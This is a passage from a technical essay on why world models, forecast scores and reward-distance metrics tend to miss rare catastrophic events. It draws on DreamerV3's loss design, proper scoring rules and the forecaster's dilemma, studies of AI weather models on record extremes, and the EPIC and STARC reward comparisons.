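symlog(x) = sign(x) log(|x| + 1)

which turns 1,000,000 into 13.8. This can badly distort an average. If the crash probability is one in 10,000 and the inputs don't reveal whether a crash will follow, a predictor trained with squared error learns the average compressed cost, 0.00138. Converting that back gives an expected cost of 0.00138, when the true figure is 100.

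For rewards and returns, Hafner and colleagues avoid the distortion by predicting probabilities for a series of exponentially spaced bins and averaging the bins' values, weighted by those probabilities. If the probabilities are right, so is the expected penalty. But they designed the training loss to depend only on the probabilities, so that large rewards would not produce large gradients. Understating the crash bin's probability a hundredfold therefore adds 0.00036 to the loss whether the bin represents a penalty of 10 or 1,000,000.

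They divide returns by the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles, or by 1 if that range is smaller than 1. A crash on fewer than 5 per cent of imagined trips doesn't widen the range much, so its return is still enormous compared with the others after scaling.

### What free bits can hide

DreamerV3 turns each camera frame into a set of discrete variables with an encoder. A separate dynamics predictor has to predict these variables before the frame arrives, and at every step the loss includes the term

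max(1, KL(encoder||predictor))

measured in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. Below 1 nat the term is constant, so it gives the predictor no reason to improve at that step. This allowance, known as *free bits*, keeps the encoder from discarding information merely to make the variables easy to predict.

One nat is a hundred times the ε of 0.01 in the earlier tables. By the two-outcome formula, if the predictor puts a crash at one in a million, the encoder can put it at up to 9.5 per cent before the KL reaches 1 nat. DreamerV3 also mixes 1 per cent of a uniform distribution into both sets of probabilities, which narrows this gap. Each value of a 32-value variable then gets a probability of at least about one in 3,200. If the predictor gives a crash that minimum probability, the encoder can put it at 18 per cent, some 580 times higher, and the loss still gives no signal. This could happen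 when a frame leaves it unclear whether the car has hit something.

Free bits do not remove a crash from the loss when the encoder identifies it clearly. The KL at that step is then about 8 nats, and all of it counts because the threshold applies to each step separately. If the threshold applied to the average over all steps, a crash on one step in 10,000 would add only 0.0008 nats to the average, which could stay below the threshold. An ambiguous crash also counts in full if the rest of the frame is hard to predict, because the threshold applies to the KL of all the variables together.

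The rule can even lead the model to overstate the probability of a crash. If everything else in the frame were perfectly predictable, ordinary steps would not lower the crash probability unless it was above 63 per cent, while each recorded crash would raise it whenever it was below 37 per cent. Real frames are seldom so predictable, so this effect is probably small.

DreamerV3 computes its image and reward losses after the encoder has seen the real frame, so they do not correct the predictor. They mainly teach the model to recognise a crash that has already happened. These calculations apply only to DreamerV3. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap) introduces a new training objective for DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4.

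### Infrequent events in trained models

Meyer, White and Machado (2023) provide early evidence in *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* that small models lose infrequent transitions first. They trained models, some with continuous internal states and others with discrete ones, on a million random-walk transitions in small grid worlds. In one world, the agent has to pick up a key and open a door, and each can happen only once in an episode of up to 10,000 steps.

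Meyer and colleagues then ran a policy that goes straight to the goal, both in the real grid and in each model, and compared the states it reached over 30 steps. The continuous models had trouble predicting that the agent would pick up the key and pass through the door. The discrete models predicted both events more accurately. The difference vanished once the networks were large enough, so the continuous models had evidently lacked capacity rather than data. Today's world models are much larger, but they also have to represent much larger worlds.

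A model can also learn a rare pattern but fail to use it when the evidence calls for it. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (Xiao, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with a benchmark called TailWorld. Each scene contains two objects that always look the same, but the rule governing how they bounce and their relative mass varies, and only a collision reveals it. The model watches a demonstration that includes a collision, then half a second of a new scene before any contact, and predicts the next five seconds. Xiao and colleagues compute two reference futures for the new scene, one under the demonstrated rule and one under a rule common in training. Rare rules always make up 5 per cent of training samples, and the common rule is 1, 4 or 16 times as frequent.

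In the examples they plot, an earlier method called MaNGO follows the common rule more closely after the collision, even though the demonstration showed a rare one. Their own method, RIFT, first adapts every known rule to the demonstration. It then picks the rule e with the lowest value of

E_e − τ log n_e

Here E_e combines how badly the adapted rule fits the demonstration with how far it has moved from the original rule, n_e is the rule's frequency in training, and τ sets how much frequency counts. With τ at 1 and a ratio of 16 to 1, the rare rule's E_e has to be lower by more than log 16, or 2.8. With a ratio of a million to 1, it would have to be lower by more than 13.8. RIFT's average position error in two-dimensional scenes was 0.09 metres, compared with 0.18 for MaNGO, the next best.

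When the demonstration is ambiguous, favouring the common rule is correct under Bayes' theorem. A car with τ set to zero would treat black ice as no less likely than dry asphalt whenever the view was unclear. The rare rules in TailWorld are 50,000 times as frequent as a one-in-a-million crash, so the experiment shows a bias only at moderate rarity. The bias is probably stronger for rarer events.

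Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, looked for the moments when a model's predicted return goes wrong. They had released world models imagine 60 steps of an Atari game, then replaced selected imagined transitions with the real ones. A separate detector read the score and the end of the game from the frames. Replacing the transitions around true events, where the player scores or the game ends, removed a median of 70 per cent of the error in return. Replacing the same number of random transitions removed 17 per cent, and replacing those with the worst pixel error removed 15 per cent. Replacing event transitions removed more error than replacing random ones in 39 of 44 combinations of game and model, although the models generated event frames about as accurately as other frames.

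In the game Freeway, a simple deterministic model reproduced 9 per cent of scoring events at the right step and only 15 per cent within eight steps of it, so most of the missed events were absent rather than mistimed. A diffusion network, which builds each frame by removing noise, reproduced 94 per cent after training on the same data. The same network without random sampling reproduced 95 per cent, so the network's design seems to explain the improvement. Restoring the events also improved planning. When the models ranked eight candidate plans, the median normalised loss from choosing the top-ranked plan fell from 0.57 to 0.14.

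These events are not very rare, since they and their neighbouring steps make up a median of 16 per cent of each rollout. Liu and Tang also use only the sign of each reward, so an error about a huge loss counts no more than one about a small loss. With losses of realistic size, the error would presumably be concentrated in even fewer steps.

### How planners find a model's errors

A model error that affects few situations can affect nearly every plan the planner chooses. Suppose a planner chooses among 1,000 routes that all have the same hazard, with an expected loss of 100, and the model has missed the hazard on ten of them. A randomly chosen route has a 1 per cent chance of being one of the ten, but the planner picks one of them every time because the model predicts a smaller loss on them.

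*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that a world model is nearly always exploitable, meaning that some policy has a higher value than another in the model but a lower value in reality. The theorem covers finite environments and any set of policies that leaves some room to vary the action probabilities freely. Such a pair of policies exists unless the policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, or all have equal value in one of the two. The proof compares the direction of policy change that raises value fastest in the model with the one that does so in reality. If these directions ever differ, some small change improves the policy in the model and worsens it in reality. The rankings are identical if the directions agree everywhere. The result still holds among policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic.

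The policies in the reversed pair may differ by a negligible amount, so the paper also defines a version with a tolerance g. A model is exploitable under this version only if one policy is better by more than g in the model and the other is better by more than g in reality. This definition works poorly for catastrophes. In the running example, the fast road is better by 4 in the model, but if the true crash rate is one in 10,000, the slow road is better by 95 in reality. The model counts as unexploitable at a tolerance of 4, even though the planner loses 95 per trip.

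With rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation error of at most ε per step, the paper proves that the model is safe in this sense whenever 1/(1 − γ) is at most

½ [1 + g + √((1 − g)² + 4g/ε)]

Rescaling the costs to this range turns a tolerance of 4 into 0.000004. At that tolerance, the guarantee covers planning horizons of at most 1.04 steps if ε is 0.0001, and at most 2.6 steps if ε is 0.000001.

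### Correcting the errors with new data

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to repair models where data are thin, because planners exploit errors mostly there. A person picks the more realistic of two imagined trajectories, and training raises the probability the model gives that trajectory. They choose the comparisons from situations in which several copies of the model disagree. In a 10-by-10 maze, with a program that knew the true dynamics in place of the person, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent. The same number of comparisons from evenly chosen situations raised it to 93.2 per cent.

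People can easily see that a car should not pass through a wall, but they cannot tell from two short clips whether a crash has a probability of one in 10,000 or one in a million. The copies of the model may also make similar predictions about a hazard that is missing from all of their training data.

In *PROWL*, Güzel, Seidenschwarz and colleagues (2026) collect new experience instead. They train an adversary to act in Minecraft so that a video world model predicts the results badly, then retrain the model on a mixture of these failures and ordinary recordings. A KL penalty keeps the adversary close to a policy learned from human play. For comparison, they give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training using only experience from the human-like policy.

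On 300 recordings of tasks that the training had not included, the error in predicted motion was 28.2 before the extra training, 25.6 after extra training without an adversary, and 24.6 after training with PROWL. On the hardest tenth, the figures were 37.1, 31.6 and 29.4. Extra training without an adversary therefore accounted for about 70 per cent of the improvement in predicted motion, but only about 30 per cent of the reduction in error in the model's internal representation. Güzel and colleagues ran each configuration once, so random variation could account for some of the smaller differences.

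When they weakened the penalty, the adversary learned to swing the camera wildly, which produced large prediction errors but taught the model little of use. The adversary's reward also has no term for how serious an error's consequences are, and Liu and Tang's results suggest that the size of a visual error may not reliably indicate this.

Selecting trajectories by prediction error can also distort the probabilities the model learns. Suppose 10,000 fast approaches to a bend include one crash, and the method keeps the 100 approaches with the largest errors. If the crash is among them, the crash rate in the training data is one in 100 instead of one in 10,000. Minecraft's responses over a few seconds are fairly predictable, so the distortion probably matters little there. In traffic, a developer would have to weight each kept trajectory by the inverse of its chance of selection to recover the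 true rate.

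## Whether forecast scores can see the tail

Developers test a trained world model by scoring its forecasts against new outcomes. Under some scores, a forecaster does better by exaggerating every danger. Under others, honest forecasts do best, but the score hardly changes when a model misstates a rare event. No score can reliably distinguish a heavy tail from a light one. Weather forecasting is a well-documented test case, because AI weather models are world models of the atmosphere and their forecasts can be checked within days.

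### Proper scoring rules

A *scoring rule* turns a forecast distribution Q and an outcome y into a penalty. Write S(Q, P) for the average penalty when outcomes really follow P. The rule is *proper* if, for every P and Q,

S(P, P) ≤ S(Q, P)

A forecaster who believes P then cannot expect a lower penalty from reporting anything else. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, describe the two most popular proper rules for numerical outcomes:

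- The log score is −log Q(y), the same log-loss that developers use in training.
- The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz. Here F(z) is the forecast probability of an outcome no larger than z, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome was no larger than z and 0 otherwise.

The squared difference inside the integral is the *Brier score* at threshold z, so the CRPS adds up Brier scores over all thresholds.

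The amount by which S(Q, P) exceeds S(P, P) works as a distance between model and truth. For the log score, this distance is forward KL. For the Brier score of a crash, it is (p − q)², which is tiny when both probabilities are. If the true crash rate is again one in 10,000 and the model's is one in a million, the Brier distance is about 10⁻⁸.

| Score | Average for a perfect forecast | Average for the model | Increase |
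|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.00102 | 0.00138 | 35% |
| Brier score of a crash | 0.00009999 | 0.00010000 | 0.01% |
| CRPS of the loss | 99.99 | 100.00 | 0.01% |

The model understates the expected loss by 99 per trip, but its CRPS is only 0.01 worse. The log score looks much better here, but only because the forecast doesn't include camera images, which would swamp the difference.

Different scores can also rank the same models differently. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) compares five toy models that each predict a single value. One is wrong by 0.1 everywhere. Another is exactly right except on a fifteenth of the range, where it is wrong by 2. This model ranks first of the five if the penalty is the error raised to the power 0.2, but fourth if the penalty is the squared error. In the paper's experiments with real models,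 the model tuned on a given score did not always do best on that score.

### Mixing in a heavy tail

*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) proves that no proper score can separate distributions by their tail index, the exponent that determines how fast large losses become rare. Suppose the true distribution is P, and the forecast Q mixes P, with weight 1 − a, and a heavier-tailed distribution R, with weight a. Like the earlier mixtures that stay close to a model in KL, Q has the tail index of R for any a above zero, but its average score approaches the best possible as a shrinks to zero.

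The proof is short. If outcomes follow the mixture, the average score is the same mixture of two averages:

S(Q, Q) = (1 − a) S(Q, P) + a S(Q, R)

S(P, Q) = (1 − a) S(P, P) + a S(P, R)

Since the score is proper, S(Q, Q) is at most S(P, Q), and S(Q, R) is at least S(R, R). Combining these gives

S(Q, P) − S(P, P) ≤ (a/(1 − a)) × (S(P, R) − S(R, R))

The last bracket does not depend on a, so the whole right-hand side goes to zero with a, provided the averages are finite.

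For example, let P and R be the power laws mixed earlier, with tail indices of 3 and 1.1, and let a again be one in a thousand. The average CRPS rises from 0.3 to 0.3000004, and the log score rises by at most 0.001. But the forecast probability of a loss above 10,000 rises about 40,000-fold, from one in a trillion to about one in 25 million.

In this example the forecaster is too pessimistic. The opposite error, which matters more for safety, is a model that leaves out R when one trip in a thousand really follows it. By the same reasoning, the penalty for this omission is at most a × (S(P, R) − S(R, R)), where P is now the model. The CRPS again differs from the best possible by 0.0000004, and the log score by at most 0.0007.

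Asking forecasters to report the tail index itself doesn't help. Suppose some score for reported indices were always lowest, on average, for the correct one. When outcomes follow P, reporting 3 must then give a lower average score than reporting 1.1. Mixing a small enough share of R into P changes the average scores too little to reverse this, but it makes 1.1 the correct answer. So no such score exists. No score can elicit the variance alone either, but the variance can be computed from the mean and the mean square, and scores exist for both. Brehmer and Strokorb prove that, under mild conditions, no finite list of well-behaved, scoreable quantities determines the tail index.

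The theorem assumes that forecasters may report mixtures. If everyone agrees that losses follow an exact power law above some known point, the log score identifies the index, and analysts commonly fit it this way. But then the information about the far tail comes from the assumed shape, and the score is only used to fit the index to recorded losses.

Forecasts about any finite threshold can still be scored. A developer can score the forecast probability of a loss above 10,000, or a high quantile such as the loss that one trip in a thousand exceeds. The average loss over the worst thousandth of trips also has a proper score if the forecaster reports it together with that quantile. Brehmer and Strokorb point out that users often want these quantities, and that the tail index is mostly a means of extrapolating to them. The difficulty is then a lack of data, because a score for losses above 10,000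 provides little information until such losses occur.

### Judging forecasts only after disasters

Lerch and colleagues show that judging models by how well they forecast the disasters that happened can make the best forecaster look bad, even though it seems a natural way to focus on the cases that matter. They call this problem the *forecaster's dilemma*. Experts were judged in the wake of a disaster after the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter, but the scientists won their appeal.

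In the simulation, each day's outcome is normally distributed with variance 2/3 around a mean that varies from day to day with variance 1/3. An ideal forecaster knows the day's mean. A second forecaster knows only the long-run distribution, and an "extremist" knows the day's mean but always adds 2.5 to it.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all days | CRPS, days with the highest 5% of outcomes | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all days |
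|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
| Long-run | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The extremist scores by far the worst over all days but the best on extreme days. Extreme days are extreme mostly because of chance, which no forecaster could have known about. When the outcome is 2, the ideal forecast is centred on 0.67 on average, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's is centred on 3.17, which is only 1.17 too high. If the weather were highly predictable, the ideal forecaster would score best on extreme days too, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard to foresee.

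This problem affects honest forecasters even if nobody exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) gives the example of a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday and then checks whether its forecast was good. Even a well-calibrated forecast of demand will look too low on such days.

Giving disasters extra weight causes a milder form of the same problem. If the penalty for each outcome y is multiplied by a weight w(y), the best report becomes a distribution proportional to w(y)P(y) instead of P(y). Suppose crashes happen once in 10,000 trips and a developer counts each crash 1,000 times. The best report is then a crash probability of 9 per cent. If only crashes count, the best report is that every trip will crash. A developer can safely select cases by their forecast, however, for example by taking all the trips to which the model gave a crash risk of about 1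 per cent and checking whether about 1 per cent of them crashed.

### Weighting thresholds

The usual remedy is to put the weight on the thresholds z inside the CRPS. To concentrate on values above t, one integrates only from t upwards:

∫ₜ^∞ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

This *threshold-weighted* CRPS scores every case. If the outcome is below t, it still penalizes false alarms, meaning any probability the forecast placed above t. The score remains proper, and the last column of the table shows that it ranks the three forecasters correctly again. It can't distinguish forecasts that differ only below t. The theorem on tails also applies to it, because even a high threshold is finite.

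Weighting a score also doesn't add evidence. Lerch and colleagues tested how often various scores distinguished a normal distribution, which was the truth, from a heavier-tailed alternative with the same mean and variance. For thresholds far out in the tail, the ordinary log score distinguished them much more often than the weighted scores did. The Neyman-Pearson lemma explains this result. It shows that when one of two forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their total log scores. In the vehicle example, the difference in score between the perfect forecast and the model reaches twice its standard error after roughly 65,000 trips (about 6 crashes) with the log score and 160,000 trips (about 16 crashes) with the Brier score. The lemma assumes that one forecast is correct, which is seldom true of world models, so a developer who cares only about large losses still has reason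 to use a weighted score.

### AI weather models and broken records

AI weather models learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and many now have lower average error than physics-based models. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can also forecast record-breaking weather. It compares three of them, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It counts a temperature or wind speed as a record if it falls outside ERA5's range for that place and month from 1979 to 2017.

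For record-breaking events, HRES had smaller errors than the AI models. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated the margins by which records were broken, and their errors grew with the margin. Zhang and colleagues took this as evidence of a structural limit on extrapolation. In a KIT (2026) press release, Sebastian Engelke, a co-author, called physics-based models "indispensable" for the most extreme events.

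The comparison selects cases by their outcome, so it is subject to the forecaster's dilemma. It also compares two different kinds of forecast. A model trained on squared error learns to predict the average of the possible futures, which is smoother than any one of them. HRES simulates one possible future, which may include a record. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, add that even an ideal forecast of the average would show growing errors. In the simulation above, the ideal forecast falls short by two thirds of the outcome, so its error grows from 1.33 to 2 as the outcome rises from 2 to 3. Growing errors are therefore consistent with a limit on extrapolation but don't prove one.

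Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, try to measure how much information each forecast holds, regardless of its bias. They use the same four models, with forecasts for 2020 on a global grid of 29,040 points. For each model, place and lead time, they use a fitted rule to convert the single-valued forecasts into probabilities. The rule must never give a lower chance of extreme heat for a higher forecast. They then score all cases with the threshold-weighted CRPS. With monthly records as the threshold, GraphCast beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time.

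The conversion corrects the AI models' underforecasting of extremes, but the researchers fit it to the same year that they score. Each grid point has 702 forecasts per lead time but on average only about one heat record, so the fit has very little data at the record threshold. As a check, they scored Pangu-Weather and HRES using a conversion fitted to 2018 and 2019. The ranking mostly held at the 1st and 99th percentiles, but scores generally fell further short of their potential as the thresholds became more extreme. The result is better evidence of what a forecaster could extract from GraphCast than of what GraphCast provides without the conversion.

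The choice of data is also disputed. According to Biegert and colleagues, the main analysis by Zhang and colleagues checked the AI models against ERA5 but checked HRES against its own centre's estimates of the weather. In a separate comparison that used the centre's estimates for all models, HRES still did better than the AI models.

### The price of a false alarm

Zhang also co-wrote *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study that shows how much the ranking depends on the score. It compares HRES with Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and Microsoft's Aurora on 708 forecast start times in 2022. All four models start from the same estimates of the weather, and the study checks their forecasts against those estimates. The table converts the study's error rates for heat records on land, pooled over lead times of one to ten days,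 into counts per 100 records that occurred.

| Model | Records forecast | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather | 18 | 82 | 18 |

HRES catches the most records and raises by far the most false alarms. Squared error on record days alone leaves out the false alarms, and HRES generally ranks first on it, as it did for Zhang and colleagues. The study also uses a threshold-weighted squared error, which covers all days. Suppose the record is 40 degrees. A forecast of 39 and an outcome of 41 is a miss, with a penalty of 1 under this score. A forecast of 41 and an outcome of 39 is a false alarm, with a penalty of 3. The record-days score gives the miss a penalty of 4 and the false alarm none.

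Under the threshold-weighted squared error, HRES does considerably worse than all three AI models at longer lead times, and false alarms make up 86 per cent of its penalty for heat. After the same kind of conversion to probabilities as in the earlier study, neither HRES nor the AI models score consistently better. Biegert and colleagues attribute most of the differences to how often each model forecasts extremes, since the forecasts contain similar amounts of information about when extremes will occur.

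The three-to-one ratio comes from the mathematics of forecasting an average, and Biegert and colleagues warn against reading it as an economic cost. A user can apply a real cost ratio to the counts in the table. Compared with Aurora, HRES misses 26 fewer records and raises 88 more false alarms. HRES is therefore the better choice only if a missed record costs more than about 3.3 false alarms. For disasters the ratio is usually much higher. In the vehicle example, a crash is 200,000 times as bad as an unnecessary trip on the slow road.

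This favours HRES only if the user takes each forecast literally. A weather service could instead issue a warning whenever Aurora's forecast comes within about a degree of the record. If the models' forecasts contain similar information, this lower threshold would catch many of the missed records but also cause more false alarms.

### Ensembles and record heat

A fairer comparison would use models designed to give probabilities. An *ensemble* produces several dozen forecasts from slightly different conditions, and the share that break a record is the forecast probability of a record. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles, WeatherNext 2 and an operational version of GenCast, with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. The comparison covers forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five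 days ahead, and again defines records by the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017.

Three days ahead, the Brier score for record heat was 24 per cent lower for WeatherNext 2 than for the physics-based ensemble, and 21 per cent lower for GenCast. Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. Records happened 1.48 times as often as the physics-based ensemble predicted, whereas the frequency predicted by WeatherNext 2 was within about 3 per cent of the actual one.

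A simple statistical correction of the physics-based ensemble's bias and spread reduced its complete misses to between 9 and 16 per cent, as few as the AI models had. So the raw ensemble missed many records because its forecasts were too cool or too tightly bunched, both of which are easy to correct. But the corrected ensemble improved on the original's Brier score by only 14 per cent, partly because it predicted too many records.

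Van Velthoven and colleagues test four AI ensembles on a coarser grid, also over land in 2022, and raise the threshold step by step beyond the records of 1979 to 2021. For heat forecasts two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted CRPS was 18 to 34 per cent better than the physics-based ensemble's when the threshold was the old record, and 55 to 62 per cent better when it was two standard deviations beyond the record. The standard deviation here measures how much the local monthly maximum varies from year to year.

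Most of this gain came from cases in which the temperature stayed below the threshold. For WeatherNext 2, with the threshold at the old record, the share was about 99 per cent. Only 28 cases exceeded the highest threshold, and many of them may have come from the same heatwaves. On those 28, the full CRPS of WeatherNext 2 was 18 per cent worse than the physics-based ensemble's. But that ensemble had forecast such heat 8.3 times as often as it occurred, which gave it some of the extremist's advantage. The dilemma makes the comparison on these 28 cases unreliable, but someone who fears only the misses could reasonably want to know about it.

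The gains were larger for extreme cold. At the highest threshold, WeatherNext 2 had a threshold-weighted CRPS of 0.38 degrees on the cases that occurred, against 0.74 for the physics-based ensemble. The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Three of the four AI ensembles beat the physics-based one at the old record, but two of those lost their advantage at higher thresholds and longer lead times. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, was worse throughout.

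### Which record counts as the truth

The two ensemble studies disagree about the same physics-based system. One finds that it forecasts too few heat records, and the other finds that it forecasts too many at the highest threshold. The studies use different grids and thresholds, and they also check the forecasts against different data. Wessel and colleagues mainly use the European Centre's own starting estimates for its forecasts, while Van Velthoven and colleagues mainly use ERA5. By Wessel and colleagues' count, the European Centre's estimates contained 795,818 heat records over land in 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 were in both. Many of the others fell on nearby dates or at neighbouring grid points.

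The choice of reference data affects the rankings. When Wessel and colleagues switched to ERA5, the physics-based ensemble had a better Brier score for records than either AI ensemble three days ahead, but not three and a half days ahead, when it was daytime over most land. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched away from ERA5, the three AI ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based one at the old heat record but mostly did better far beyond it. They also repeated the comparison of single-valued forecasts for 2020. On days of record heat or cold, the AI models had smaller errors than HRES when judged by ERA5 but larger errors when judged by the European Centre's estimates. On days of record wind, HRES had smaller errors with either source.

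Weather stations provide a more independent check. Against 5,778 of them, Wessel and colleagues found that WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for heat records by 10 per cent three days ahead and by 19 per cent three and a half days ahead. But 50 to 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one. A grid cell averages over many kilometres, so it can easily miss a local peak. So far, the AI ensembles seem better at record heat and the results for wind are mixed, but both studies cover a single year.

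Researchers still disagree about whether AI models can extrapolate. Physics World (2026) reports that Zhang and Engelke are now testing probabilistic AI models and suspect that these have similar limits. Wessel and colleagues accept that their results do not rule out such limits. A local record is also a weak test of extrapolation, because a temperature that is new to London may be ordinary in Madrid, and a global model has learned from both. These records are also not very rare compared with the crashes in the vehicle example. In the 2020 data, roughly one case in 700 was a monthly heat record, which is about 1,400 times as frequent as a one-in-a-million crash. Wessel and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to remove the strongest events of some type from the training data for every region, retrain the model and see whether it can still forecast them.

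## Distances between learned reward functions

A planner that assigns the wrong penalty to a crash still plans badly, even if its world model gives the right crash probability. In many systems, the penalty comes from a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each transition between states. Developers learn this function from people's comparisons, ratings or demonstrations rather than writing it by hand. They then evaluate it by measuring its distance from a reward function they trust, and a rare state can again contribute very little to that distance.

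Suppose a learned reward is right except in one state, where it is 1,000 too high, and that state makes up one in a million data points. The mean absolute error is then 0.001 and the mean squared error is 1. But a policy that always stays in that state earns 1,000 less per step than the learned reward indicates.

Either average error gives an upper bound on this gap when multiplied by a measure of how far the policy has moved from the data. For mean absolute error, the multiplier is a coverage constant like the κ in the simulator bounds. Here it is 1,000,000, because the policy is always in a state that makes up one in a million of the data, so the bound is 1,000,000 × 0.001 = 1,000. For the root of the mean squared error, which is 1 here, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives a multiplier of √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-square divergence of the policy's visits from the data. This multiplier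 is 1,000, so the bound is again 1,000. Both bounds are exact in this case, so a low average error limits the *regret*, the value lost by following the wrong reward, only if the multiplier is also limited.

### EPIC

Average error can also be large between two rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. Neither does *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s', for any bounded function Φ. Over a long trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ of the starting state, which is the same for every policy.

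Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, designed the EPIC distance (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison) to ignore both changes. It first replaces each reward R with a standard form,

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where the developer chooses the distributions from which S, S' and A are drawn independently. Any shaping term in R cancels against the averages. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over a *coverage distribution* of transitions, also the developer's choice. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

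If the reward depends only on the state reached, the first step just subtracts a constant, so a rare state's effect is easy to calculate. Suppose ordinary rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and the learned reward is wrong in only one state, which has a coverage of one in a million and an average true reward.

| Error in the rare state | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | EPIC distance |
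|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.71 |

For small errors, the distance is half the error times the square root of the state's coverage. EPIC is therefore sensitive to a catastrophe with a realistic penalty, but it may miss differences in ordinary rewards. If two reward functions both give a crash a reward of −1,000,000 but rank all ordinary outcomes in opposite orders, their distance is only 0.001.

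These figures assume an exact calculation. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that the standard form requires access to all transitions, which is feasible only in small environments. In larger ones, developers estimate the distance from samples. A sample of 100,000 transitions has a 90 per cent chance of missing the rare state, in which case the estimated distance is zero however large the error is.

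Gleave and colleagues demonstrate the problem with Mirage, a reward they designed to defeat such distances. An agent has to steer around a wall to reach a goal, and Mirage matches the true reward except near one remote spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 with coverage from random movement and 0.00005 with coverage from an expert. Both figures were lower than those for any of the four reward functions they had learned from data. Yet policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30, compared with −5 for policies trained on the true reward. Coverage from a mixture of expert and random movement raised the distance to 0.397, because the agent often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

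They also prove a bound on regret:

regret ≤ 16K × ‖R‖ × EPIC distance / (1 − γ)

Here ‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true reward. K is the largest ratio, at any time step, between how often either reward's best policy makes a transition and how often the coverage distribution contains it. If one of these policies is certain to reach a state that has a one-in-a-million probability under the coverage distribution, K is at least a million. With γ = 0.99 and ‖R‖ = 1, the distance would then have to be below 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the regret under 1.

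### STARC

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) identifies a further weakness in the bound. ‖R‖ can be enormous even when all policies earn nearly the same, so a regret that is small relative to ‖R‖ may still be most of the difference between the best and worst achievable values. *STARC* compares regret with that difference instead, and shows that EPIC gives no bound on regret measured this way.

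Their STARC metrics (Standardised Reward Comparison) have three steps. The first standardises the reward using the environment's own transition probabilities, for example with

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

where S' now follows the true dynamics and V is the value of some fixed policy under R. The second step divides the result by its size, and the third measures the distance between the two rescaled rewards. For any such metric there are constants U and L with two properties. If the learned reward prefers one policy to another, switching to the preferred policy loses at most U × distance × (best value − worst value) in true value. For some pair of policies, the loss is at least L × distance × (best value − worst value). A small distance is thus both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case regret.

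In tests on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, a STARC metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, compared with 0.778 for EPIC.

The weight STARC gives a rare outcome depends on the available policies, because its guarantee covers all of them. If the car can drive into a wall at will, a learned reward that omits the crash penalty is far from the true reward, however rarely crashes appear in the data. If crashes happen only by chance, on one fast trip in a million, STARC weights the penalty by that probability. A reward that subtracts 1,000,000 per crash is then at distance zero from one that ignores crashes and subtracts 1 per fast trip, because both lower the expected reward of a fast trip by 1. The EPIC distance between these two rewards is about 0.71.

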